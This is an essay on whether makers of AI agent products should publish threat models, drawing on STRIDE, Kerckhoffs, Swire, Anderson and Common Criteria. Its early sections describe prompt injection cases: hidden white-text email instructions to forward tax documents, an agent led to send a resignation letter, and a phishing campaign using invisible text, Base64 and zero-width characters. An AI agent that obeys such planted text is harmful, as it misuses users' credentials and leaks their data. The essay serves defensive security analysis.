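# Should Developers of AI Agent Products Publish Formal Threat Models?

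## What a threat model of an AI agent contains and what publishing it means

A threat model describes what a system is, what can go wrong with it, what its makers do about that, and how well those measures work. Software companies have written threat models since the late 1990s, mostly for their own engineers. Companies that sell AI agents now have to decide whether to publish theirs. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) urges all software makers to do so. The obvious worry is that attackers will read the documents too.

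An agent product is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. A simple example is an assistant that reads a person's mail and can send replies. The model only takes in and produces text. The rest is ordinary software called the harness, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines as the "external execution system" that turns a model into an agent. The harness logs in to the mailbox, chooses which messages to show the model and keeps notes between sessions. It also runs a loop, which *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes. The harness gives the model the current state, scans its output for a request to use a tool, runs the tool, returns the result, and repeats these steps until the task is complete. If the output contains a request to send a message,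 the harness sends it unless a permission rule makes it ask the user first.

The safety of such an assistant therefore depends on more than the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes four layers (model, harness, tools, environment) and warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

### How a received message becomes an action

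Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent treat it as an instruction. Suppose a stranger sends the user a friendly email with a paragraph in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. When the user later asks for a summary of unread mail, the harness fetches the unread messages and puts their text into the same context as the user's request. If the model then generates a call to the send tool, the harness executes it with the user's credentials, even though the stranger never had access to the account and the user never opened the email.

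A developer cannot reliably prevent prompt injection by telling the model to ignore orders in messages. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it processes both instructions and data as a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one. Training it to favour the user's instructions, or marking the stranger's text as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. David C calls the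 model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its privileges.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker against the browser agent in its Atlas product. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the results. The attacker planted an email ordering the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user then asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on it and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI used such findings to train a more resistant version of the agent, but considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

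*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) models the attacker as an outsider who knows nothing about the system's internals and can carry out the attack just by placing content where the agent will find it. Criminals have started doing so. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which one email carried a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for their AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The common hiding methods were HTML comments, invisible text, Base64 encoding and zero-width characters.

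### The parts of the record

A threat model of the mail assistant starts with its assets, the things worth protecting: the contents of the mailbox, the login token that the harness holds, and the user's reputation as a sender. It then lists the attackers. The most obvious is a stranger who can write to the mailbox, but *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also lists suppliers of tampered components, insiders, and anyone who takes over an outside service that the agent relies on. A developer may reasonably decline to defend against some of these attackers, but readers need to know which ones.

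A trust boundary is a point in a system where data or commands pass between parts that the developer trusts to different degrees. The mail assistant's two most important trust boundaries are where the text of a message enters the model's context and where the model's output becomes a command to the mail server. At the second, Dehghantanha would treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the harness must check before acting on it.

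A mitigation is a measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful. For example, the assistant might ask for confirmation before it sends anything, as OpenAI's browser agent does for email. This mitigation depends on an assumption, which is a condition that the developer relies on without enforcing it. Here, the assumption is that the user reads the recipient and the text before clicking "send". The residual risk is the risk that remains after the stated defences. It includes the risk that a tired user clicks without reading, and the risk of attacks that the confirmation step doesn't cover. In the campaign that Mascellino describes, the hidden text could make the assistant present a phishing message as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so that the user would open it. The assistant sends nothing in that attack, so it never asks for confirmation.

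The developer can write two kinds of statement from this analysis. "The assistant sends no message until the user has approved its recipient and text" is a claimed property, a security promise specific enough that someone can report a case where it fails. "A message may distort the assistant's summary of it" is a disclaimed property, a protection that the developer says the product does not provide. "We take prompt injection seriously" is neither, because it doesn't specify a protection that the product provides or lacks.

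### Four questions and six categories

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent years on threat modeling at Microsoft, organises the work around four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why he worded each as he did. The mail assistant's developers might answer the first question, "What are we working on?", with a diagram showing the mailbox, harness, model, tools and trust boundaries. The second, "What can go wrong?", produces the list of threats. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" rather than "How will we fix it?" because fixing is only one option. A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. For example, requiring confirmation before sending mitigates the threat of unwanted mail, while removing the send tool eliminates it but also removes much of the reason to buy the product.

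The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* replaces "good" with "good enough", which Shostack finds useful for beginners but weaker as a long-term standard. This question matters most to outside readers, because a document that answers only the first three gives them the developer's intentions but no evidence about the results. For the mail assistant, the evidence might be a test of how often planted messages trigger a send request and how often users approve those requests.

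STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, is one way to look for answers to the second question. It comes from *The threats to our products*, a memo of 1 April 1999 in which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked all Microsoft product teams to apply STRIDE during design. The memo ran in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, did not become public for more than a decade. Kohnfelder, its first author, now argues for publishing threat models. The memo defines a threat as any potential occurrence with an undesirable effect, a vulnerability as the characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack as the action that exploits the vulnerability. For the mail assistant, the threat is that private mail reaches a stranger, the vulnerability is that the harness carries out every send request, and the attack is the note in white type.

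| STRIDE category | Meaning | A threat to the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing as another user or system | A stranger forges the user's own address, and the assistant treats the message as a note from its owner |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Text in a message plants a false entry in the assistant's memory, which affects later sessions |
| Repudiation | Acting without leaving proof of who did it | The log contains a sent payment request but no sign of whether the user or a stranger's message prompted it |
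| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | The assistant forwards tax documents to an outside address |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable or unusable | A message sends the assistant into an endless search that exhausts the user's quota |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that the attacker should not have | A stranger who could only write to the mailbox can now send mail from it |

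One injected message can involve threats from most of these rows, and analysts differ on where to file it. The 1999 memo lists "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process" under elevation of privilege, which is close to a model obeying instructions from a stranger. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) also uses that category for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its rules. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) files injected text under tampering, which it splits in two because an attacker's data can cross one boundary where the harness builds the prompt and another where it runs tools. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applied STRIDE to a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and classified most of the threats as tampering or information disclosure. Two developers with identical defences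 could therefore publish quite different tables, so a buyer would do better to compare the properties they claim.

The practice of disclaiming security properties is as old as STRIDE. Kohnfelder and Garg, who introduced it, did not expect a product to resist every threat, and they thought it often reasonable to leave denial-of-service threats unaddressed, provided that the team identified each case and gave its reasons.

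### Documents that are easily confused with a threat model

General lists of threats describe agents as a class. OWASP, an open security community, publishes two of them. OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises its first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives. OWASP (2026) then revised its older Top 10 for applications built on language models, this time checking expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* notes that prompt injection kept first place. MITRE ATLAS is a larger catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, with mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes its move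 to monthly releases and its new material on agents. A developer can use any of these to help answer "What can go wrong?", but a buyer can't learn from them whether a particular mail assistant asks before it sends.

A system card is a developer's account of a model and the tests it went through. It may contain an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim in a given test, but this rate depends on the test environment as much as on the model. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) cites two results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. In a constrained coding environment, the attacker failed after 200 attempts. In a graphical environment with broader reach, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Someone choosing a mail assistant built on that model would need to know which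 of the two settings it resembled, which depends on the harness.

A vulnerability report concerns one flaw in one product. For example, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without a click from the victim, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Whether a finding counts as a flaw may depend on the threat model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Publish your threat model!* describes how a researcher reported a way around macOS permissions in the coding tool Cursor and was told that the issue fell outside the developers' threat model. Because the developers had not published a threat model, customers could not tell whether the exclusion predated the report.

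Kohnfelder and Shostack count any document that answers the four questions as a threat model, whatever its label, and say that bug bounty rules (the terms on which a company pays for reported flaws) can be one. A formal threat model must also be structured and complete enough that someone can check the product against it. It does not need to involve mathematical proof.

### Between secrecy and full publication

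Between sharing nothing and publishing its full internal threat model, a developer has several options. The most limited is to share it only with a regulator or an auditor. Medical device makers already give threat models to US regulators when they seek approval, as Kohnfelder and Shostack point out. Outsiders then learn that someone competent reviewed the threat model, and perhaps what the reviewer concluded, but not what the product leaves unprotected.

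Under a confidentiality agreement, customers can also read the threat model. A company about to give the mail assistant to its whole staff can read the assumptions and ask about them. But it usually gets the document only after drawing up a shortlist, and independent researchers don't get it at all. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider this better than sharing nothing, though they think it yields the benefits of publication only in part or at a higher cost.

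A public threat model is one that anyone can read without a contract, and it will normally be edited. Kohnfelder and Shostack recommend mostly routine edits: removing staff names, trade secrets and links to internal tickets, reducing the level of detail, restoring any context lost in the cuts, and having someone reread the result as an attacker would. They advise against deleting threats that the product already handles, because readers will assume the omission is an oversight. A developer can disclose that a defence exists and what it is for while keeping its workings private. One precedent is the security target, a document for certified security products that states what the evaluated product claims to protect and under which assumptions.

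A public account can also be quite short. Considus, a small developer, makes a server that lets an AI read and send mail. Its *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes each of the server's defences and where it fails. Considus removed some tools instead of guarding them, and the server refuses certain recipients depending on where their addresses appeared. Considus calls this a journal post, not a threat model, but it contains the limits that a buyer would look for.

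A threat model needs a version and a date, whatever its form. Kohnfelder and Shostack would revise it after new features, after incidents, and when an attack on someone else's product makes the developer ask, "Could this kind of attack work against us?" An agent product's threat model goes out of date quickly because developers train models with particular harnesses in the loop, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* observes, and a change to the model or the harness can alter how the agent behaves.

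### The readers

Buyers want to know whether the product covers the threats they care about, and what they must add themselves if it does not. Integrators, who build the product into something larger, need more detail. A firm that connects the mail assistant to its payment system has to know whether the harness checks outgoing requests or leaves that to the payment system. It is seldom obvious who is responsible for what. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as merchants, and users, and a single product may involve them all. Security researchers look for the properties the developer claims, so that they know what would count as a break.

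Most users will never open a threat model, and some would find the name alarming. They need practical advice based on it. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* tells users to give an agent access only to the data a task requires and to review the details before confirming an action, but says this may not prevent every attack. Rivals may also copy a published threat model. Kohnfelder and Shostack think a company that does this mostly harms itself, since the copied text will not match its own product and readers may notice.

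Attackers will look first at the assumptions and the disclaimed properties. From the mail assistant's document they would learn that a confirmation step guards sending but nothing guards the summaries, so they would aim their injections at the summaries. A patient attacker could learn the same from a trial account, but testing takes time and leaves traces. David C expects that attackers will have to refine an injection before it works, and advises defenders to watch for the failed tool calls that come first. A document that helped attackers avoid those failures could be useful to them even if it contained no secret. Attacker uplift is the extra success, speed or reach that attackers gain from a disclosure, compared with what they could learn anyway. The case against publishing depends on how large that uplift is.

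## What theory says about publishing or hiding a security design

People argued about whether to keep security designs secret long before computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an article on military ciphers that listed six requirements for a good one. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. An army has to give its cipher method to everyone who sends or reads messages, so it should expect the enemy to get a copy. It can still protect the key, a short value that determines how the method scrambles a given message, because only a few people need it and they can change it at will.

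Kerckhoffs's principle is narrower than the slogans drawn from it. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that designers must treat a method as public while creating it but don't have to make it public. In a comment that appears in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, the security researcher Steve Bellovin points out that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret".

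Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in 1975 as the principle of open design. They went further than Kerckhoffs by saying that a design should not be secret. If a mechanism relies on keys or passwords instead of attackers' ignorance, many reviewers can examine it without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it suits their purpose. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. But they offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and noted that some people used to military security would still hide a design. Those people accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but thought secrecy made breaking in harder and, especially, raised the risk of getting caught.

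Only some defences in an agent product pass Kerckhoffs's test. If the mail assistant's harness sends nothing until the user has approved the recipient and the text, a stranger who knows this rule still has to fool the user. The login token is a proper key because it is small and easy to replace. The developer may also run a filter that looks for suspicious phrases in incoming mail. An attacker who knows the phrases can avoid them, and the developer can't issue a new filter as easily as a new password. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer can still use the filter and keep its phrases secret, but the mailbox should stay safe if they leak.

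### When secrecy works

This still doesn't settle whether a particular document should be public. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy under Clinton, tried to reconcile the cryptographers' distrust of obscurity with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki summarises in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, who may learn of a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, who may learn that they have a problem or how to fix it. He rates each effect high or low, which gives four combinations. The last column of the table below applies them to the mail assistant.

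| Swire's category | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | A line from the mail assistant's threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Low | High | The user must approve the recipient and text of every message |
| Military and intelligence | High | Low | These exact patterns set off an alert |
| Information sharing | High | High | Nothing checks the summaries for distortion |
| Public domain | Low | Low | The assistant uses a language model |

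Most of the dispute about public threat models is over lines like the one about summaries, which warn customers about a weakness and also point attackers to it.

How much such a line helps attackers depends on what they could find out anyway. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the same theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but if he survives he won't fall in again, and neither will any friends he can tell about it. Secrecy is therefore less useful the more often attackers can try, the more they learn from each attempt and the more widely they share it. Secrecy protects software poorly on all three counts. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. Someone with a single copy would hesitate to experiment, but a hacker with plenty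 of copies can lose eleven, get in with the twelfth and post the method online.

Swire makes an exception for surveillance. Unlike a pit, a hidden camera doesn't reveal itself to the trespasser who encounters it, so it works as well on the tenth visit as on the first. The nearest equivalent in an agent product is monitoring for odd sequences of tool calls, and Swire's reasoning supports keeping its triggers secret.

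The mail assistant is a mass-market product. Anyone can open an account, send themselves messages containing injected instructions, see which ones work and describe the results on a forum. By Swire's reasoning, hiding the assistant's general design would bring the developer little benefit.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices and enter them in the accounts. Outsiders can send invoices but can't see how the agent handles them, and the accounts department may investigate after a few strange ones. Attackers get few attempts and learn little from each, so the manufacturer has a good reason to keep the agent's design private. However, the agent is probably built on a commercial product that attackers can practise on. They still can't study the manufacturer's own configuration in advance, such as which accounts the agent can reach and the sum above which a person checks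 the payment. Swire's model therefore supports a public threat model for the commercial product and a private one for the manufacturer's installation.

Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, objected to the model in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a reply to Swire on a security mailing list. He argued that Swire had confused two meanings of "attack": looking for flaws in a program and breaking into somebody's live system. In his account, people normally look for flaws in a copy they control completely, where traps matter little because researchers can reset the program after every experiment. Aitel named web applications as one of the few cases where people do their research on a program that runs elsewhere.

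That exception covers many agent products. The developer of a hosted mail assistant can watch the experiments, close the accounts running them and change the harness overnight, much as Swire advises defenders to keep filling in old pits and digging new ones. A secret design probably stays useful longer in a hosted product than in a downloaded program. Hosting gives less protection against an attacker who spreads the experiments over many accounts.

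The variables are also hard to measure. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, singled out how much attackers learn from each attack, which Swire calls L. Defenders who underestimate L make bad decisions, because they expect attackers to need weeks for something that takes much less time. Swire agreed that L is often hard to estimate, and his 2001 draft contains some evidence that defenders can also overestimate it. Network security experts told him that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers follow a script they don't understand and fail when one step goes wrong. A public threat model is unlikely to help these attackers directly, but it might help whoever writes their scripts, so a developer mainly needs to know what the more skilled attackers have already worked out.

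### Anderson's equivalence argument

Swire treats disclosure's help to attackers and its help to defenders as separate quantities. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson gives conditions under which the two cancel out.

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, began with a result about software reliability. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, so each hour of testing finds fewer than the last. If developers fix every bug that testing finds, a large program fails at a rate of roughly *K/t* after *t* hours of testing, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing therefore halves the failure rate. In security, a failure means an attacker finds a hole.

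Now suppose that closing the system makes bugs λ times harder to find, for both attackers and testers. The testers' *t* hours of work then find only as many bugs as *t*/λ hours would on an open system, so more bugs remain. An attacker with full access would find these at a rate of *K*/(*t*/λ), or λ*K/t*. But the attacker lacks full access, which divides the rate by λ and gives *K/t*, the same as for an open system.

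With *K* = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing, attackers need about 10,000 hours to find a hole in the open system. The closed system has had the equivalent of only 2,000 hours of testing, so someone with full access would find a hole in about 2,000 hours. An outsider needs five times as long, or also about 10,000 hours.

Anderson allows that openness may still matter in practice. He compares his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue on average. Governments that auctioned radio spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different sums, and economists can use the theorem to find out why, because at least one of its conditions must have failed. Anderson's own result assumes that a system has enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them at once.

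Developers of ordinary software already fail to meet the last condition. Anderson cites a study that found IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers then delay installing the fixes because they fear breaking something else. With prompt injection, developers can block a particular attack but can't fix the underlying vulnerability, so finding a new variant may help an attacker more than the same discovery by a tester helps the defence.

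The assumption of independence also fails. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for about twenty years with special processors that few outsiders had examined. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Prompt injections are related in a similar way, since they all exploit the model's inability to separate instructions from data, and one success suggests where to try next. Either side of the argument could cite the bank case, because obscurity seemed to protect a weak design for two decades, but nobody strengthened the design before that protection quickly failed.

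Attackers also don't search at random. In Anderson's extreme case, a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who needs just one will find it in about a thousand hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about a thousand bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is one in a thousand. Defenders do better when they can concentrate on the parts that attackers are likely to choose, and a public threat model shows both outside researchers and attackers which parts those are.

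Anderson's argument is also difficult to apply here because he was writing mainly about source code, which contains hundreds of bugs. A threat model makes individual coding errors only slightly easier to find. It reveals weak assumptions and missing defences, and a product may have only a handful of those, too few for his averages to be meaningful. His theorem therefore does not prove that publishing a threat model would be neutral.

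In Anderson's experience, vendors depart from the ideal by keeping quiet about flaws and shipping patches only when something like television coverage forces them to. He and his colleagues once gave a vendor a grace period before publishing, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. If publicity gets flaws fixed, keeping the design secret delays the repair.

### The case for publishing and the roadmap objection

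Kohnfelder and Shostack base their argument less on theories of bug-finding than on what readers need. Customers assessing a product have to work out what its designers were worried about, even though the designers have usually written this down. Source code doesn't solve this problem, because some decisions never appear in it, and readers can't tell whether the designers left out a missing check on purpose. An integrator who has the threat model can also remove checks that the product already performs.

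They also think publication improves criticism. When Apple and Google designed their system for notifying people of exposure to COVID-19, many objectors attacked designs they had only imagined, or feared that nobody had analysed the risks. A public document on risks and mitigations gave both sides something specific to argue about. Shostack also recalls that publishing a security analysis in 2001 helped the privacy company Zero-Knowledge Systems, where he worked, avoid some tedious disputes. These are recollections by advocates, who did no formal survey and suggest that others test their claims.

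Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the objection that a threat model gives attackers a roadmap. They say it describes how a developer has secured a product, not how to break it. If it would help an attacker, the product probably has a real vulnerability, which the developer should remove instead of hiding. They say they have met only one kind of exception, in which a team did its threat modeling after the product had shipped and couldn't remove a weakness without breaking compatibility with older versions. Even then, they would tell customers, who could decide how urgently to upgrade.

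This is a good reply when the developer can make the repair in reasonable time. It is less convincing when a product has several gaps and a small team must leave some open for a year. In their practical advice, Kohnfelder and Shostack call missing or ineffective mitigations "invitations to attack" and accept that publication may make such gaps easier to find and exploit, which they regard as a reason to close them.

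Another of their replies concerns Natanz, the Iranian nuclear site, where the Stuxnet worm apparently succeeded even though Iran presumably guarded the site's operating details as a state secret. They conclude that dedicated attackers "create their own roadmaps". But whoever built Stuxnet had far more time and money than the ordinary sender of phishing mail. The case shows that secrecy can fail against such an opponent, though it doesn't show whether secrecy made the attack harder, which is what concerned Saltzer and Schroeder's dissenters.

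Their comparison with product manuals is stronger. Manuals and release notes also help attackers a little, but companies publish them because they help honest readers much more. Kohnfelder and Shostack accept that publishing a threat model likewise makes sense only where the benefits exceed the effort and the risk. The disagreement is then about how large the benefits, effort and risk are, and they don't estimate any of them.

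### Mavaddat's dilemma

Mavaddat's *Should We Publish Threat Models?* responds to an earlier essay version of their argument, which he had discussed with Kohnfelder. He doubts that the benefit can be separated from the risk. A threat model detailed enough to help a customer has to describe trust boundaries, internal assumptions, fallback behaviour and how the company prioritises its risks, and an attacker can infer the company's trade-offs from these details. A threat model general enough to be safe is little more than marketing. In his view, removing the sensitive parts doesn't solve the problem, because the rest often loses its meaning without them.

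He is right about some facts. Suppose the mail assistant checks recipients against an outside service and sends the message anyway if the service doesn't answer. Integrators badly need to know this, but so do attackers, who may be able to slow the service down. Warning integrators without also informing attackers seems difficult.

Other facts are useful only to customers or only to attackers. The exact score at which a detector raises an alarm would help an attacker but is almost useless to a customer. Customers gain a lot from a warning that the summaries are unguarded, which attackers could soon discover anyway. Mavaddat treats usefulness and danger as rising together as a document becomes more specific. If they depend partly on different facts, a developer can write a document that is more useful than Mavaddat's dilemma allows without making it equally dangerous.

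Mavaddat has accepted that a public document about security boundaries can be both safe and useful. Shostack + Friends Blog reports that after Mavaddat's essay, Shostack asked him about the shared responsibility models that cloud companies publish to show which protections they provide and which they leave to the customer. Mavaddat called these "incredibly effective" at communicating who is accountable, but said they were not threat models because they don't list threats in detail. Shostack then asked whether such a document would become a threat model once someone added a list of threats, and then a list of controls. They disagree partly about what to call a threat model.

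His other main criticism is harder to answer. A threat model records what the designers intended, but the programmers may have built something different, or the product may have changed since. Readers can easily mistake the intention for a guarantee. They may also assume that a secure component makes their whole system secure. For example, a company might connect the mail assistant to a workflow tool that approves every request automatically. The developer's statement that the assistant sends nothing without approval would still be true, but the protection would be gone, because the developer assumed that a person would read the message.

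For this reason Mavaddat thinks a misleading threat model can be worse than none. He doesn't oppose publication altogether, but wants developers to decide first who the document is for, what it assumes and how they will maintain it. Claimed properties partly address his concern. A researcher can try to break a claim such as "No message leaves without approval by a person, in version 4, with the default settings", and the company with the workflow tool can see that it no longer meets the claim's conditions. But a precise claim can still be false, and a reader who never checks it may become more confident than before.

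### Weaknesses that nobody can fully fix

Both sides in this exchange mostly had ordinary software in mind, where the developer can usually fix a weakness once someone has found it. OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both doubt that anyone can fully fix prompt injection. Developers therefore can't answer the roadmap objection by waiting for a complete fix before publishing, since they might never publish.

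In his 2001 draft, Swire considers such a case, in which the defenders have patched every hole they can and one flaw remains. Disclosing it would tell more hackers how to exploit it without suggesting any improvement to the defence, so it may be rational to keep quiet. His example is the periods in history when the best codebreakers could read anything that the best codemakers sent. He allows that disclosure might slightly raise the chance of a fundamental breakthrough, but it would also lead to extra attacks in the meantime.

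Applied to agents, this is the best theoretical argument for secrecy, but it leaves out what users can do. Users can't repair a broken cipher, but they can stop sending secrets in it. Swire gives the example of the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States during the First World War. British intelligence decrypted the telegram, then went to great trouble to make the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government, because the Germans would have behaved differently if they had suspected that their codes were insecure.

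Users of the mail assistant can change their behaviour too. They can keep it away from the mailbox that receives bank statements, or let it draft messages but remove its permission to send them. An employer can keep it off the finance team's accounts. None of this requires a cure for prompt injection. In Kohnfelder and Shostack's similar compatibility case, customers can eventually move to a repaired version. Customers of an agent product have no such version to wait for, so the warning is more valuable to them.

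What attackers gain also depends on what the developer discloses. They gain nothing from another document saying that agents are open to prompt injection, which is already common knowledge. They gain more from learning which of a product's paths lack a second line of defence, and most from a prompt injection message that works. Knowing about the general risk and those paths would help a customer decide what to connect. A working message would help mainly researchers and attackers, and a threat model can leave it out.

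### How much uplift a warning can pay for

The comparison between warning users and helping attackers can be put as a small formula. Call a task exposed if the assistant reads a stranger's text while it has the power to do damage. The expected loss is the number of exposed tasks, multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds in each, multiplied by the average cost of a success. Suppose that publication cuts exposed use by a share *d*, because some readers become more careful, and raises attackers' chance of success by a share *u*. If the average cost stays the same, publication multiplies the expected loss by (1 − *d*)(1 + *u*). The loss is unchanged when this product equals 1, which gives

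*u* = *d* / (1 − *d*).

In a hypothetical example, customers run a million exposed tasks a month, and attacks succeed in ten of them. If publication cuts exposed tasks by 20 percent, to 800,000, the attackers' success rate would have to rise by 25 percent, from 10 to 12.5 per million, for there still to be ten successful attacks a month. Publication therefore leaves customers better off on average if it raises the success rate by less than 25 percent, and worse off if it raises it by more.

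| Cut in exposed use (*d*) | Uplift at which expected loss is unchanged (*u*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |

When few people change their behaviour, the tolerable uplift is only slightly larger than the cut in exposed use. A document that nobody acts on can't justify any uplift, at least through this channel. If outside researchers use a published document to find flaws and the developer fixes them, *u* falls, possibly below zero.

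Mavaddat's worry about false confidence also fits the formula, as a negative *d*. If readers mistake the developer's intentions for guarantees and expose 10 percent more tasks, the loss rises by 10 percent even if attackers learn nothing. Publication would have to reduce attackers' success by about 9 percent to offset this increase.

Publishing can also shift losses from customers who read the threat model to those who don't, even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose that readers account for 40 percent of exposed use and halve that use, while everyone else changes nothing. That makes *d* 20 percent overall. With an uplift of 25 percent, the total loss stays the same, but the readers' loss falls by 37.5 percent and everyone else's rises by 25 percent. A developer could reduce this unfairness by making the careful settings the default, so that people who never open the document get some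 of the benefit.

Applying the formula in practice requires measuring both quantities. Evidence on *u* so far comes mostly from related subjects. For example, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks spread faster after full disclosure of software vulnerabilities, which are usually much more specific than anything in a threat model. The formula also ignores the value of the work that cautious users give up, and it treats all exposed tasks as equally dangerous. If the readers who cut back were mostly those with little to lose, the true benefit is smaller than *d* indicates.

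The developer's interests may differ from its customers'. Customers are safer when they cut back on exposed use, but they may then use the product less or buy a cheaper version without the send tool. Swire noted in 2001 that a software company may not fully count the benefits that openness brings to others whose systems depend on its product. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which he separates the security reasons for secrecy from the competitive ones. A developer that keeps its threat model private on security grounds may also have competitive reasons, and customers can't easily tell which led to the decision.

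## The record of Common Criteria security targets

Makers of smart cards, firewalls and operating systems have published structured security claims for more than 25 years under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for security evaluation. This is probably the longest record of vendors publishing such claims where attackers can read them. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) describes the standard as a merger of three older ones, from Canada, the United States and Europe. By March 2021, 31 governmental organisations had joined the arrangement for recognising certificates, of which 17 issued certificates and 14 accepted those issued elsewhere. sec-certs, a project at Masaryk University in Czechia that collects the public documents, had data on 6,788 certificates in August 2026.

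To get a certificate, a vendor writes a security target. A private testing laboratory then checks the product against it, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Each evaluation has an assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product resists more kinds of attack.

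### From threat to requirement

A security target first defines what the laboratory will examine, which may be a whole product or only part of one. It then lists threats, assumptions about how and where people will use the product, and organisational security policies, which are rules the product must follow regardless of the threats. The vendor derives objectives from these. The product must meet some of these objectives, and its surroundings must meet the others, such as correct installation by administrators. The vendor then turns the product's objectives into requirements, taking most of them from a catalogue in the standard so that vendors who promise the same thing use the same words.

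In the rationale, the vendor argues that every threat has an objective that addresses it and that the requirements are enough to meet the objectives. A reader can trace any threat to a requirement, or find that only an assumption addresses it. The security target covers the first three of Shostack's four questions, and the laboratory tries to answer the fourth in its evaluation.

The table applies these parts to the mail assistant. Its last column follows the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *ST sanitising for publication* (2006), which sets the international rules for the public version of a security target.

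| Part | Example for the mail assistant | What the vendor may cut before publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Product boundary and description | The harness and its approval screen, but not the model or the mail server | Proprietary details of the design |
| Threats | A stranger's message makes the assistant send out private mail | Nothing |
| Organisational policies | The employer requires a log of every message sent | Nothing |
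| Assumptions | The user reads the recipient and text before approving | Nothing |
| Objectives | No message leaves without the user's approval | Nothing |
| Requirements | The harness blocks the send tool until the user approves that exact text | Proprietary details in refinements and notes |
| Summary of security functions | The approval screen and the log | Proprietary details, but every function stays on the list |
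| Rationale | Why approval of the exact text is enough to stop the threat | Proprietary details |

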